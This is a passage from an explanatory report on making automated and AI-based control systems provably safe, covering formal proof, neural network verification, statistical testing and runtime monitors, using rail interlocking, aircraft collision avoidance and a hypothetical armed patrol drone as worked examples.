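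auth(*t*) ∩ auth(*u*) = ∅,

which means that no section belongs to both. An operation "give section *s* to train *t*" has the precondition that no other train holds *s*. The engineers prove that if the requirement is true before the operation and the precondition is met, the requirement is still true afterwards. They also prove that it is true when the system starts. It follows that no sequence of operations can ever break it.

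The next step, called refinement, brings the model closer to a program. The engineers might replace the sets with a table, owner[*s*], that holds the number of the train that may enter section *s*, or zero. A linking statement connects the two versions:

*s* is in auth(*t*) exactly when owner[*s*] = *t*.

They then prove that every change to the table corresponds to one the abstract model allows. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* describes the same sequence at Siemens, where engineers refine a model until it is concrete enough for a program to generate Ada code from it.

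On line 14, this work covered the safety-critical software on the trains, along the line and in the ground equipment. The proofs show only that the code meets the specification, so safety still depends on the specification being correct and on the brakes performing as it assumes. The proofs also do not cover faults in the computer that runs the code, so Matra combined B with a specially coded processor designed to detect them.

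*Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023) reports that the safety-critical software on Paris Metro Line 14 was still in version 1.0 in 2007 and that nobody had found a bug in it. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) says the software still protects the line after its recent extension. Both accounts come from CLEARSY or people connected with it, and the company has an interest in reporting success because it sells the main tool for the B method. Still, a serious software fault on a busy metro line would have been difficult to hide for a quarter of a century.

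### Why railways suited formal proof

A railway interlocking has few states compared with a power grid. Points are left or right, a track section is occupied or clear, and a route is locked or free. The 7 sets of points and 7 track circuits at Namêche have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. Adding the routes and locks makes the number far larger but still finite, and software can search the combinations. Line flows on a grid can take any value in a range, and a change in one place alters flows throughout the network.

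Railways also control who enters their tracks. Line 14 has its own tunnels and doors along the platform edges, so its environment model can leave out cars, cyclists and most pedestrians. Level crossings are the exception, and any guarantee there depends on a classifier's error rate.

Stopping the trains is also usually safe. If a track circuit fails or two records disagree, the interlocking can turn the signals red until a person resolves the problem. Designers can therefore treat any doubt as a reason to stop. Stopping can create other dangers, such as passengers stuck in a hot tunnel, but these develop slowly enough for staff to respond. The grid has no equivalent of an all-red state, which is why Malik's shield could run out of acceptable actions, something that rarely happens with an interlocking.

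### How standards and regulators treat learned components

Safety standards for industrial equipment were written for software like line 14's. IEC 61508, the general standard, has four safety levels. Suppliers have certified train control software developed with B at the highest level, which for equipment in continuous use requires less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Running 1,000 trains day and night would take more than 11 years to accumulate that many hours, and a single failure-free run of that length would still be weak statistical evidence. Testing alone therefore cannot show that a learned component meets this level. Conventional software also relies on proof and strict development rules, but most of those rules cannot be applied to a neural network because nobody writes its internal logic line by line. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct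 faults at its three higher levels.

The most detailed official advice on newer AI is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued it on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the controllers in a substation.

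The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. They also advise operators to prefer an established technology if it meets the need, and to let data flow out to an AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back into the control network. CISA acknowledges that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires, and that current international AI standards mostly address office computing.

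The guidance also tells operators to set thresholds at which a process reverts to conventional automation or manual control. It doesn't supply the numbers. An engineer might decide that if a learned model's predictions of line flow have been wrong by more than 5% for 60 seconds, conventional control must be in charge:

G (H≤60 (error > 5%) → conventional).

Such a rule is easy to check if the conventional system is ready to take over and staff still know how to use it. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may lose their manual skills.

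All this advice is voluntary, and the EU AI Act's binding duties for infrastructure AI do not apply yet. In North America, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets binding reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. A commentator on Energy Central notes that almost all of NERC's mandatory cybersecurity standards predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it. A utility therefore has to work out for itself whether an AI tool is compatible with them.

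### Where AI operates equipment and where it advises

Paris Métro Line 14 is driverless, but its safety software follows rules that engineers wrote and proved correct. Such rule-based automation has operated trains and protected power lines for decades. Learned systems have a much smaller role in direct control, and in power grids that role is mainly at the edges of the network.

RAND researchers modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that software adjusting heating and cooling in commercial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Software that moves electricity use to cheaper hours improved reserves but had little effect on prices. Automatic control of wind-farm turbines saved almost nothing. According to CISA, some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads.

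A single mistake by one of these systems does little harm, such as leaving a building cold or starting a washing machine late, but many identical mistakes at once could do more. If a program switched on half a million washing machines at the same moment, each drawing 2 kW, demand would jump by 1,000 MW, as much as a large power station produces. A limit on each household would not prevent this, so the specification also needs a limit on how fast total demand may change.

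AI mostly advises operators in control rooms. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning as a source of real-time insights and recommendations for its staff. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is using its own operations centre to test Amazon Web Services tools that could help operators plan power shutoffs during wildfires, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. The tools combine learned models with explicit knowledge of physics, because language models alone can invent answers.

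In applying the N-1 rule, learned models may help most with planning. POWER reports that Hendrik Hamann's teams at Brookhaven have trained models on voltages, power and frequency that can make some grid studies up to a thousand times faster. An operator could use such a model to scan millions of possible failures, then run a full physical calculation on the worst few thousand. An error in the fast model would matter only if it kept a dangerous failure out of the full calculation.

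AI advice can still affect the grid as much as direct control if operators routinely accept it. New York auditors who examined utilities' use of AI saw a risk in "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. One operator's use of AI can also affect its neighbours. When RAND researchers increased the number of grid operators with AI in thousands of simulations, the performance of the whole grid began to slip. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to interpret and respond to those actions. An environment model for one operator's controller therefore has to include assumptions about how neighbouring operators will behave, and those assumptions can become false when a neighbour installs new software.

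## Verifying compliance before deployment

The engineers of Paris Metro Line 14 proved their software correct before the line carried passengers, and Busard and colleagues searched a model of Namêche station for collisions. Engineers can use both methods on the patrol drone because four of its orders are now written as formulas. But the drone also relies on neural networks, and its sensors sometimes give wrong readings of the scene. Checking it before deployment therefore requires model checking, theorem proving, neural network verification and statistical trials.

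### Model checking

A model checker takes a formula and a finite model of the system, which lists its possible states and the moves between them. It searches every state the system can reach, then either reports that the formula holds on every path or returns a counterexample.

The drone's box rule gives a model small enough to check by hand. The model splits the box into ten strips, each 1 km wide and numbered from west to east. A state consists of the drone's strip and its heading, east or west, so there are 20 states. At each step, the drone either moves one strip ahead or turns round on the spot. The software forces a turn in strip 10 if the drone is heading east and in strip 1 if it is heading west. The drone starts in strip 5, heading east, and the rule is G inside.

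After one step, the drone could be in strip 6 heading east or strip 5 heading west, so the search has found three states including the start. Further steps raise the total to 6, 10, 14, 18 and 20. The seventh step adds no new states, and the search ends. None of the 20 states is outside the box, so the rule holds on every flight the model allows, however long.

Now suppose the armed drone cannot turn on the spot and drifts one strip further while it turns. The checker returns a counterexample:

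5 east, 6 east, 7 east, 8 east, 9 east, 10 east, 11 west.

Strip 11 is outside the box. The engineer can fix the fault by forcing the turn one strip earlier, in strip 9 on the way east and strip 2 on the way west. A new search reaches 18 states, all inside the box.

This result covers only what is in the model, which has no wind. Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu, in *Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2014), make similar simplifications, placing points 1.5 km apart along roads, advancing time in one-minute steps and ignoring acceleration. They also use the model checker as a planner. They give it the claim that no flight satisfies the mission's requirements, and the counterexample it returns is a flight that satisfies them.

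### When the states multiply

The checker can test the box rule on one drone at a time. A rule such as "no more than two drones in strip 10 at once" concerns the whole fleet, and if the drones react to one another, the checker has to consider their joint states. Ten drones with 20 states each have 20¹⁰ joint states, or about 10 trillion. A checker that examined a million per second would need four months, and adding an eleventh drone would extend that to six and a half years.

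Better algorithms help, but it is hard to predict which will be fastest for a given problem. Humphrey and colleagues planned a meeting of four drones with rules to keep them apart. When the map grew from 16 cells to 25, one algorithm's running time rose from about 10 seconds to more than 8 minutes, while another's stayed below 0.3 seconds. Without the separation rules, the second algorithm was slower.

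Engineers can also shrink the model through abstraction, which merges states whose differences don't seem to matter to the rule. For the strip 10 rule, they could merge strips 3 to 8 into one "middle". Each drone then has 10 states and the fleet has 10 billion, which the same program could examine in under three hours. Merging can cause false alarms. A drone in the merged model can cross the whole middle in one step, so the checker may report a crowd in strip 10 that real drones are too slow to form. Someone has to examine each alarm and split the merged state again where necessary. An abstraction that leaves out something the real drones can do is more dangerous, because the checker may then approve a fleet that breaks the rule.

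With contracts between components, an engineer can avoid checking the joint states. Suppose eight of the ten drones each guarantee never to enter strip 10. If all eight keep their guarantees, the strip can never contain more than two drones. The engineer needs only eight separate checks of at most 20 states each. But those eight drones are barred from strip 10 even when it is empty, and if the other two break down, no drone watches it. Someone also has to think of a suitable contract, which for a complicated system can be harder than running the check.

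### Theorem proving

A theorem prover works with symbols instead of particular numbers, so one proof can cover infinitely many states. An engineer supplies equations for the system, the property to prove and, usually, many of the proof's steps. The program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. If nobody finds a proof, the property may still be true, and the prover often gives no counterexample to show what went wrong.

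For example, let *d* be the drone's distance from the eastern edge and *v* its speed towards that edge. Suppose that turning reduces *v* by *b* metres per second every second. The drone will stay inside the box if, when the turn begins,

*v*² ≤ 2*bd*.

During the turn, *d* falls at the rate *v*, and *v* falls at the rate *b*, so *v*² and 2*bd* both fall at the rate 2*bv*. The inequality *v*² ≤ 2*bd* therefore remains true until *v* reaches zero. Since *v*² is never negative, *d* cannot become negative, and the drone never crosses the edge. At 30 metres per second, with *b* = 2 metres per second squared, the turn must begin at least 225 metres from the edge.

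Unlike the strip model, this proof covers every speed and position. But it requires an accurate value for *b*, which depends on the aircraft's weight and the wind. Sogokon and colleagues describe similar work that used the theorem prover KeYmaera to study the European Train Control System and safe distances between cars.

### The ACAS X proofs

Nearly all these methods have been applied to aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed, warns pilots of an imminent collision and instructs them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. It is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

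The airborne collision avoidance system ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores that its designers computed in advance. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, write that the table covers half a trillion or more cases and that verifying it directly is infeasible. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, instead determined the positions and speeds from which each piece of advice is safe, under a precise set of assumptions.

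A head-on encounter illustrates such a safe region. Two aircraft are flying level at the same height and closing at 800 feet per second when one pilot receives an ACAS X advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The standard assumptions are that the pilot responds within 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more. The aircraft then needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, for a total of 10.6 seconds. The advisory is safe if the aircraft are at least 9,000 feet apart when the pilot receives it. If the pilot takes 8 seconds to respond, they need to be another 2,400 feet apart.

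*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the theorem. With *L* for "the current advice is safe from here", it has the form

(init and *L*) → [((advisory; ?*L*) or skip; acceleration; motion)*] no collision.

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of", and the star allows any number of rounds. In each round, the system either issues new advice that passes the test *L* or leaves the old advice in force. The pilot then chooses any acceleration that complies with the advice, and the aircraft move. The proof shows that if *L* is true before a round, it is still true afterwards. The Line 14 engineers similarly proved that no operation could give one track section to two trains.

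The theorem covers advice that passes the test, but the real table can contain advice that fails it. An earlier paper from the project, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, compared the two and found cases where the real system's advice conflicted with the theorem. Finding these cases before the system entered service was probably the most useful result of the exercise.

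The first proofs also assumed that the intruding aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. Cleaveland and colleagues relaxed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently. They proved that the pilot who receives the advice always has a winning response if the intruder's manoeuvres stay within a limit. If the intruder can accelerate vertically at a quarter of gravity, the pilot's own aircraft must be capable of at least half of gravity. The proof does not cover an intruder that can outmanoeuvre the aircraft trying to avoid it, which could be a problem near small, agile drones.

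All the proofs assume that pilots follow the advice. In 2002, two aircraft with an older system, TCAS, collided over Überlingen in Germany. One crew had followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS advisory to climb.

The original proof also took hundreds of hours of human effort, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), although that paper's own method now derives an explicit safe region automatically. Allowing the system to change its advice during an encounter made the proofs much longer. Cleaveland and colleagues needed 163 steps for their simplest model and about 3,000 for each model with a change of advice.

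### ACAS Xu and neural network verification

ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft, issues advice to turn left or right. Its table of advice took up 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance and direction of the intruder, the intruder's heading and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five options: "clear of conflict", weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right.

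A network verifier takes the network's weights, a range of inputs and a requirement for the outputs. It proves that the requirement holds for every input in the range, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time. Verification is difficult because each node computes a weighted sum and passes it on if it is positive, but replaces it with zero if it is negative. An ACAS Xu network has 300 such nodes, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of positive and negative sums, far too many to check one by one.

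Verifiers avoid most of these combinations by calculating bounds. Consider a tiny network whose input *x* lies between 0 and 2 and whose output is

*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1).

The requirement is *y* ≤ 1.5. Taken separately, the first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. These bounds allow *y* to be as high as 2, so the check is inconclusive. The verifier then splits the second term into its two cases. If *x* is at most 1, the second term is zero and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is above 1, then *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The requirement holds in both cases, and the verifier had to split only one of the two nodes.

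In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues applied an early verifier to ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Two of the properties require that a network never report "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, and the verifier proved each for 42 networks. Another requires that "clear of conflict" score well when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier proved it for 41 networks after about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four.

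The verifier also found real inconsistencies. In certain situations, one network was supposed to advise either "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn, but it did neither for one input the verifier found. The researchers planned to retrain it. In 35 networks, "clear of conflict" could receive the worst score even with a distant intruder, but the designers did not consider this a fault because they had designed the networks to favour repeating their previous advice.

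The ten properties concern the advice for a given set of inputs. They do not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a collision, which depends on how two aircraft move over the following seconds. The ACAS X theorem covers this movement but holds only if the advice is safe. To show that the neural version prevents collisions, engineers would have to prove that the networks give only advice that a theorem about motion shows to be safe. Katz and colleagues named combining these two kinds of proof as a goal.

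### What current verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case. The table gives results for the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN.

| Network | Parameters | Question | Proved | Counter-example | Unsettled |
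|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-flow prediction | 4,000 to 680,000 | Do grid limits hold, within a tolerance, near a given demand? | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | Does the label survive a tiny change to the image? | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photo classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
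| VGG-16, an older photo classifier | 138 million | The same, for one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The power-flow result is encouraging for grid operators. These networks predict how to run the generators for a given demand, and the properties checked include the limits on lines, generators and voltages. But each check covers only demand close to one chosen pattern, so an operator would need many checks to cover a year's demand.

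Whether a verifier can settle a case depends on the network's design as well as its size. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the tool settled every VGG-16 case and failed on 77 of the transformer cases. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound. The transformers in the competition are also tiny and label only about 60% of their test images correctly.

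Verifiers can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one from the winner. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, far more than any rival. However, the designers of that test had removed most of the cases with counterexamples, and warn that the test may not expose a faulty verifier. ACT also had ten incorrect results elsewhere, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation. In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs that a separate program can check.

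### The perception gap

A proof that the patrol drone never attacks anything its software labels "protected" does not show that the labels are right. If the software mislabels a protected vehicle, the drone can attack it and still satisfy the formula, as in the earlier example of the lorries.

Small error rates matter over a long mission. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of protected objects and the drone encounters 200 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of no miss at all is

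0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

The drone will therefore miss at least one protected object on 87% of such missions. For a 99% chance of no miss, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000. Real errors are rarely independent, since fog or an unfamiliar ambulance design can cause many at once. If errors cluster but the average error rate stays the same, more missions will have no misses, but some will have many.

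Network verification does little to close this gap, because nobody can write a formula over pixels that is true of all images containing an ambulance and no others. The competition's image tests instead start with a labelled picture and check whether small changes to it can alter the network's output. One test moves the camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre, but a drone's camera moves several metres between frames. Rain or mud also changes the picture more than any of these tests allow.

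Ladner and colleagues also give figures for networks trained specifically to be easy to verify. One labelled 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly, but the verifier could certify the label for only 66.0% when every pixel might change by up to 2 parts in 255. A network of similar design, trained for changes of up to 8 parts in 255, labelled 57.2% correctly, and the verifier certified 35.5% for changes of that size. Training for larger changes made the network less accurate on unaltered photographs.

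Another approach is to put a second network in front of the camera software to generate the images. The competition uses this approach for a controller that keeps an aircraft on a taxiway. The verifier varies the aircraft's position and angle, along with two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and the generator turns them into a picture. Nine tools settled all 60 cases. This links the proof to the aircraft's real position, which is what matters for safety, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it may not apply to a taxiway with snow on it.

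### What trials can establish

When nobody can write a constraint as a formula, engineers have to test compliance statistically. This requires the complete system, test conditions drawn at random from those the system will meet, and a definition of failure. The test produces an upper limit on the failure rate, with a stated level of confidence.

Suppose the drone passes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this clean record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

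(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. A classifier with a 1% miss rate could still pass all 300. One failure in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To support a rate of 1 in 20,000, the team would need about 60,000 trials without a failure.

Simulation makes it practical to run many tests. Katz and colleagues mention tests of ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If the system passed every one, that would suggest a failure rate of at most about 2 in a million, but only for encounters like those the simulator generates. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for the neural network version because a finite sample can miss faults between the tested points.

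Testers can look for failures more efficiently by steering simulations towards dangerous situations, for example with the robustness scores described earlier. Cleaveland and colleagues cite one such search, for encounters that the older TCAS resolves and ACAS X does not. These searches are good at finding faults, but they cannot give a failure rate because the testers chose difficult cases on purpose. The statistical limit also applies only to the version under test, so the limit from the classifier's 300 trials no longer holds once the team retrains it.

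### Seshia and colleagues' five challenges

In 2016, Seshia and colleagues identified five obstacles to verified AI: modelling the environment, writing formal specifications, modelling systems that learn, building tools that are fast enough, and designing systems that are correct from the start.

Verification tools have improved most. Checks on ACAS Xu that took hours or days in 2017 now finish in under two minutes. Modelling a learned component has also become easier when its weights are fixed, because a verifier can read them directly. This year's competition introduced a stricter common language for stating the properties to be verified. If the system continues to learn after deployment, each change to the weights requires a new proof.

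Structured English and language models make specification formulas easier to write, but defining "ambulance" in pixels is no easier than it was in 2016. Seshia and colleagues recommended specifying what the whole system must do, such as keeping a minimum distance from people. This is still good advice because testers can measure such a requirement, even if the camera software has no formula of its own.

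Training methods that make networks easier to verify are a step towards correct design, although they reduce accuracy, as described above. Modelling the environment has progressed least. Cleaveland and colleagues made an advance by replacing one fixed flight path with a range of manoeuvres, but their intruder is a single aircraft that obeys known physics. Nobody has a comparable model of a road used by refugees, soldiers and farm vehicles.

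### An assurance case for the drone

An assurance case organises this evidence under a main claim, here that the drone obeys its five orders within its operating envelope. The team divides that claim into smaller ones and attaches to each the proofs, test results and assumptions that support it. Regulators and military safety authorities use such cases because no single method covers a whole system. The skeleton below uses illustrative figures.

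| Claim | Proved | Tested | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays inside the box or its corridor home | Software begins each turn at least 235 m from the edge: 225 m to turn and 10 m for position error | Turns cut the speed towards the edge by at least 2 m/s every second in winds up to 12 m/s | Satellite signals are genuine; the map is correct |
| Operates only in its window | Camera and weapon stay off outside the 90 minutes | Clock drifts by less than 1 second per flight | The planner entered the right times |
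| Releases a weapon only on a fresh authorisation | No release command without a live link and an uncancelled authorisation from the last 120 seconds | Radio rejects forged and delayed messages; error rate for matching the lorry to the order | No enemy has the officer's codes |
| Returns after losing its link | Software commands the turn by second 58 of an outage | The armed aircraft turns for home within 12 seconds | A jammer cannot imitate the link |
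| Makes no attack with excessive civilian harm | No release unless an officer has recorded a decision on the expected harm | Detector misses fewer than about 1% of protected objects (95% confidence, 300 clean trials) | The test scenes resemble the mission; the officer judges correctly |

Putting the columns side by side makes weakly supported claims easy to spot. The proof for the last claim covers only whether a record exists. The trials do not rule out a miss rate of nearly 1%, and at that rate the detector would miss at least one object on most missions with 200 objects. The claim therefore depends mainly on the officer, who may be looking at the same camera picture that misled the detector. A reviewer could ask for more trials, a second source of information for the officer or a ban on strikes near protected sites.

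The table can also show inconsistencies between rows, or between the table and earlier documents. The fourth claim uses the armed aircraft's real turning time of 12 seconds, not the 4 seconds in the original model, so the software must act at second 58 to meet the deadline at second 70.

The quality of an assurance case depends on the people who challenge it. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found the safety case full of errors and concluded that many of those involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. A named person should therefore be responsible for each entry in the "assumed" column and for what happens if it proves false. Software can check some of those entries during the flight, such as the assumption that the satellite signals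 agree with the drone's other instruments.

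## Enforcing constraints while the system runs

Suppose the patrol drone's manufacturer replaces its flight software with a neural network that finds more vehicles. The proof that the old software always turned in time no longer applies, and the new network may be too large for any verifier to check. Runtime assurance surrounds the network with a few simple components that take control when the network is about to break a constraint. Engineers have to prove that these components work, but not that the network does.

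Military approval rules are one reason for the interest in enforcing constraints at runtime. Hobbs (2023), of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), writes that neural network controllers are difficult or impossible to certify under the US military's airworthiness criteria because they are complex and may keep learning in service.

### Monitor, switch and fallback controller

For the drone's box order, the arrangement works like this:

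1. The main controller, which nobody has verified, proposes a command such as a new heading.
2. A monitor reads the drone's position, speed and heading. It calculates whether the fallback controller could still keep the drone in the box if the main controller stayed in charge until the next check.
3. If so, a switch passes the main controller's command to the aircraft.
4. If not, the switch gives control to the fallback controller, a simple program that banks the drone away from the edge.
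5. Once the drone is well inside the box, the monitor may hand control back.

Let *S* be the set of safe states, here those inside the box, and let *R* be the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the drone in *S* indefinitely. The main controller may stay in charge only if

every state it could reach before the fallback takes over lies in *R*.

A drone 50 metres from the edge, flying straight at it at 40 metres per second, is in *S* but not in *R*, because no turn can keep it inside the box. A monitor that acted only once the box predicate became false would therefore always be too late. If the monitor applies the condition correctly, the main controller can issue any command and the drone will still be recoverable when the fallback takes over.

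### When the drone must turn back

The previous section modelled the drone's turn as steady braking towards the edge. In reality the aircraft banks and flies a curve, so the monitor needs the radius of that curve. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the vertical part of the wings' lift supports the drone's weight and the horizontal part pulls it round:

lift × cos φ = *mg* and lift × sin φ = *mv*²/*r*.

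Dividing the second equation by the first gives

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan φ).

At 40 metres per second and 30 degrees of bank, with *g* = 9.807 m/s², a drone's turning radius is 282.6 metres. A drone flying straight at the edge must turn through 90 degrees before it stops getting closer, which brings it one radius nearer. If the monitor and switch need half a second to respond, the drone covers another 20 metres first. Its position estimate may also be wrong by 15 metres. It must therefore start its response 317.6 metres from the edge.

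Now add a 10 m/s wind blowing towards the edge. Relative to the air, the drone still flies a circle of the same radius, but the air carries the whole circle towards the edge. After 90 degrees of turn the drone is still drifting outwards at 10 m/s. It has to keep turning until its own motion cancels the wind, at the angle θ where

40 cos θ + 10 = 0, which gives θ ≈ 104.5°, or 1.823 radians.

The drone turns at *g* tan φ / *v* ≈ 0.1416 radians per second, so this takes 12.9 seconds. Its distance towards the edge in that time is

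282.6 sin θ + 10 × 12.88 ≈ 273.6 + 128.8 = 402.4 metres.

The half-second delay now adds 25 metres because the drone's ground speed is 50 m/s. With 15 metres for position error, the total is about 442 metres. A monitor set for still air could therefore let the drone fly about 125 metres outside the box, even though the drone is approved for winds up to 12 m/s.

The calculation assumes that the drone reaches its bank angle instantly, holds its height and airspeed, meets a steady wind and approaches a single straight edge. If rolling into the turn takes two seconds, the drone needs roughly 40 metres more in still air. Corners are a bigger problem because a drone flying diagonally into one has to turn through 135 degrees before it stops approaching the second edge. That takes 1.71 times the turn radius, or 482 metres, before any allowance for delay or error. A monitor that checked the distance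 to each edge separately against the 318-metre limit would let the drone fly into a corner it could not escape.

### Shields and control barrier functions

A shield, like the one in the grid simulation, replaces individual actions and leaves the main controller in charge. A shield suits the drone's authorisation order well because it can block any release command that breaks the order, and the drone can always hold fire instead. Rule checks on software agents' tool requests work similarly.

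The box order needs more foresight, because a heading that is safe for the next second may lead to a place with no way out. A shield with this foresight uses a set *W* of states. A state belongs to *W* if it obeys the rule and has at least one action after which every possible next state is also in *W*. The shield permits an action only if

every state that could follow it lies in *W*.

To find *W*, a program starts with all the states that obey the rule, deletes any with no such action, and repeats until there are none left to delete. In the earlier ten-strip model of the armed drone, the program deletes strip 10 heading east and strip 1 heading west, because from either state the drone would drift out of the box even if it turned. The shield therefore blocks "ahead" in strip 9 heading east and substitutes "turn". The grid shield checked only one step ahead and had no such set.

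In *Runtime Consultants*, Fisman and Sudit (2025) point out that shields can enforce only safety properties. A shield can keep the drone inside its permitted area but cannot make it find lorries. Their alternative, a runtime consultant, recommends the next action and adjusts if the system takes a different one, as a car's navigation system does. It can handle goals as well as constraints, but it guarantees nothing if the controller doesn't follow its recommendations.

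A control barrier function keeps a continuously moving system inside a set where it can always remain. It is a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. In every state inside the set, at least one available command must satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant. The closer *h* gets to zero, the more slowly the inequality lets it fall, so *h* never becomes negative. Software chooses the command closest to the main controller's proposal that satisfies the inequality.

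For the braking model from the previous section, with distance *d* to the edge, speed *v* towards it and maximum braking *b* = 2 m/s², a suitable function is *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*. If the drone reduces *v* at rate *u*, the inequality becomes

*u* ≥ *b*(1 − α*h*/*v*).

If α = 0.1 per second and the drone is flying towards the edge at 30 m/s, it may no longer speed up towards the edge at 525 metres. At 375 metres it must slow by 1 m/s every second, and at 225 metres by the full 2 m/s every second. The barrier function therefore intervenes earlier but more gently than a switch, which would do nothing until 225 metres and then command the hardest possible turn.

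Finding a suitable *h* for a real aircraft is difficult because its controls have limits. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes one solution, simulating a backup manoeuvre and permitting a command only if that manoeuvre would still reach a known safe set without violating a constraint on the way. The paper tests its own filter in a simulation of a modified F-16 flown by a neural network. Engineers have also flown a safety filter on a real F-16, where it kept a human pilot within limits on g-force, altitude and position while changing unsafe inputs as little as possible.

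### The ASTM F3269 standard

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM F3269-21, 2021) is a published template for runtime assurance in civil aviation. ASTM wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind and lists this edition, which replaced one from 2017, as active. The standard calls the main controller the "complex function" and the fallback controller the "recovery function". It adds an input manager that checks sensor data before the monitor or the fallback uses them.

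The standard requires two boundaries. Crossing the inner one triggers the fallback, and crossing the outer one counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. For the patrol drone, the outer boundary is the edge of the box, and the inner one lies at least 318 metres inside it. After crossing the inner boundary, the drone may return inside it and go back to the main controller, or stay safely under the fallback's control for the rest of the flight.

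ASTM also defines where the protection applies. Let *Fᵢ* be the conditions in which engineers have shown that fallback *i* works, and *Mⱼ* those in which monitor *j* detects trouble. The coverage is

(*F*₁ ∪ *F*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …),

and the designer must ensure that the system is used only there. If the drone's fallback works in winds up to 12 m/s and its monitor works only with genuine satellite signals, the coverage requires both. In a wind of 15 m/s the monitor may detect the danger perfectly and still have nothing adequate to switch to.

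Designers must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The standard recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate but lets the designer choose the figure, and it warns against using runtime assurance to excuse a badly designed main controller. It also claims a commercial benefit, since a company could upgrade the main controller after certification with few changes to the approval.

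The standard does not amount to regulatory approval. When ASTM wrote it, there was no accepted guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions. Regulators did take part in the discussion, though. The paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues that explains the thinking behind the revision has one co-author from the US Federal Aviation Administration and one from Boeing.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

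The best-documented system in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), introduced on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. Here the controller that nobody can verify is the human pilot. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns or concentrate so closely on a target that they fly into the ground. US Air Force F-16s had 34 such crashes between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people, according to DefenceTalk.

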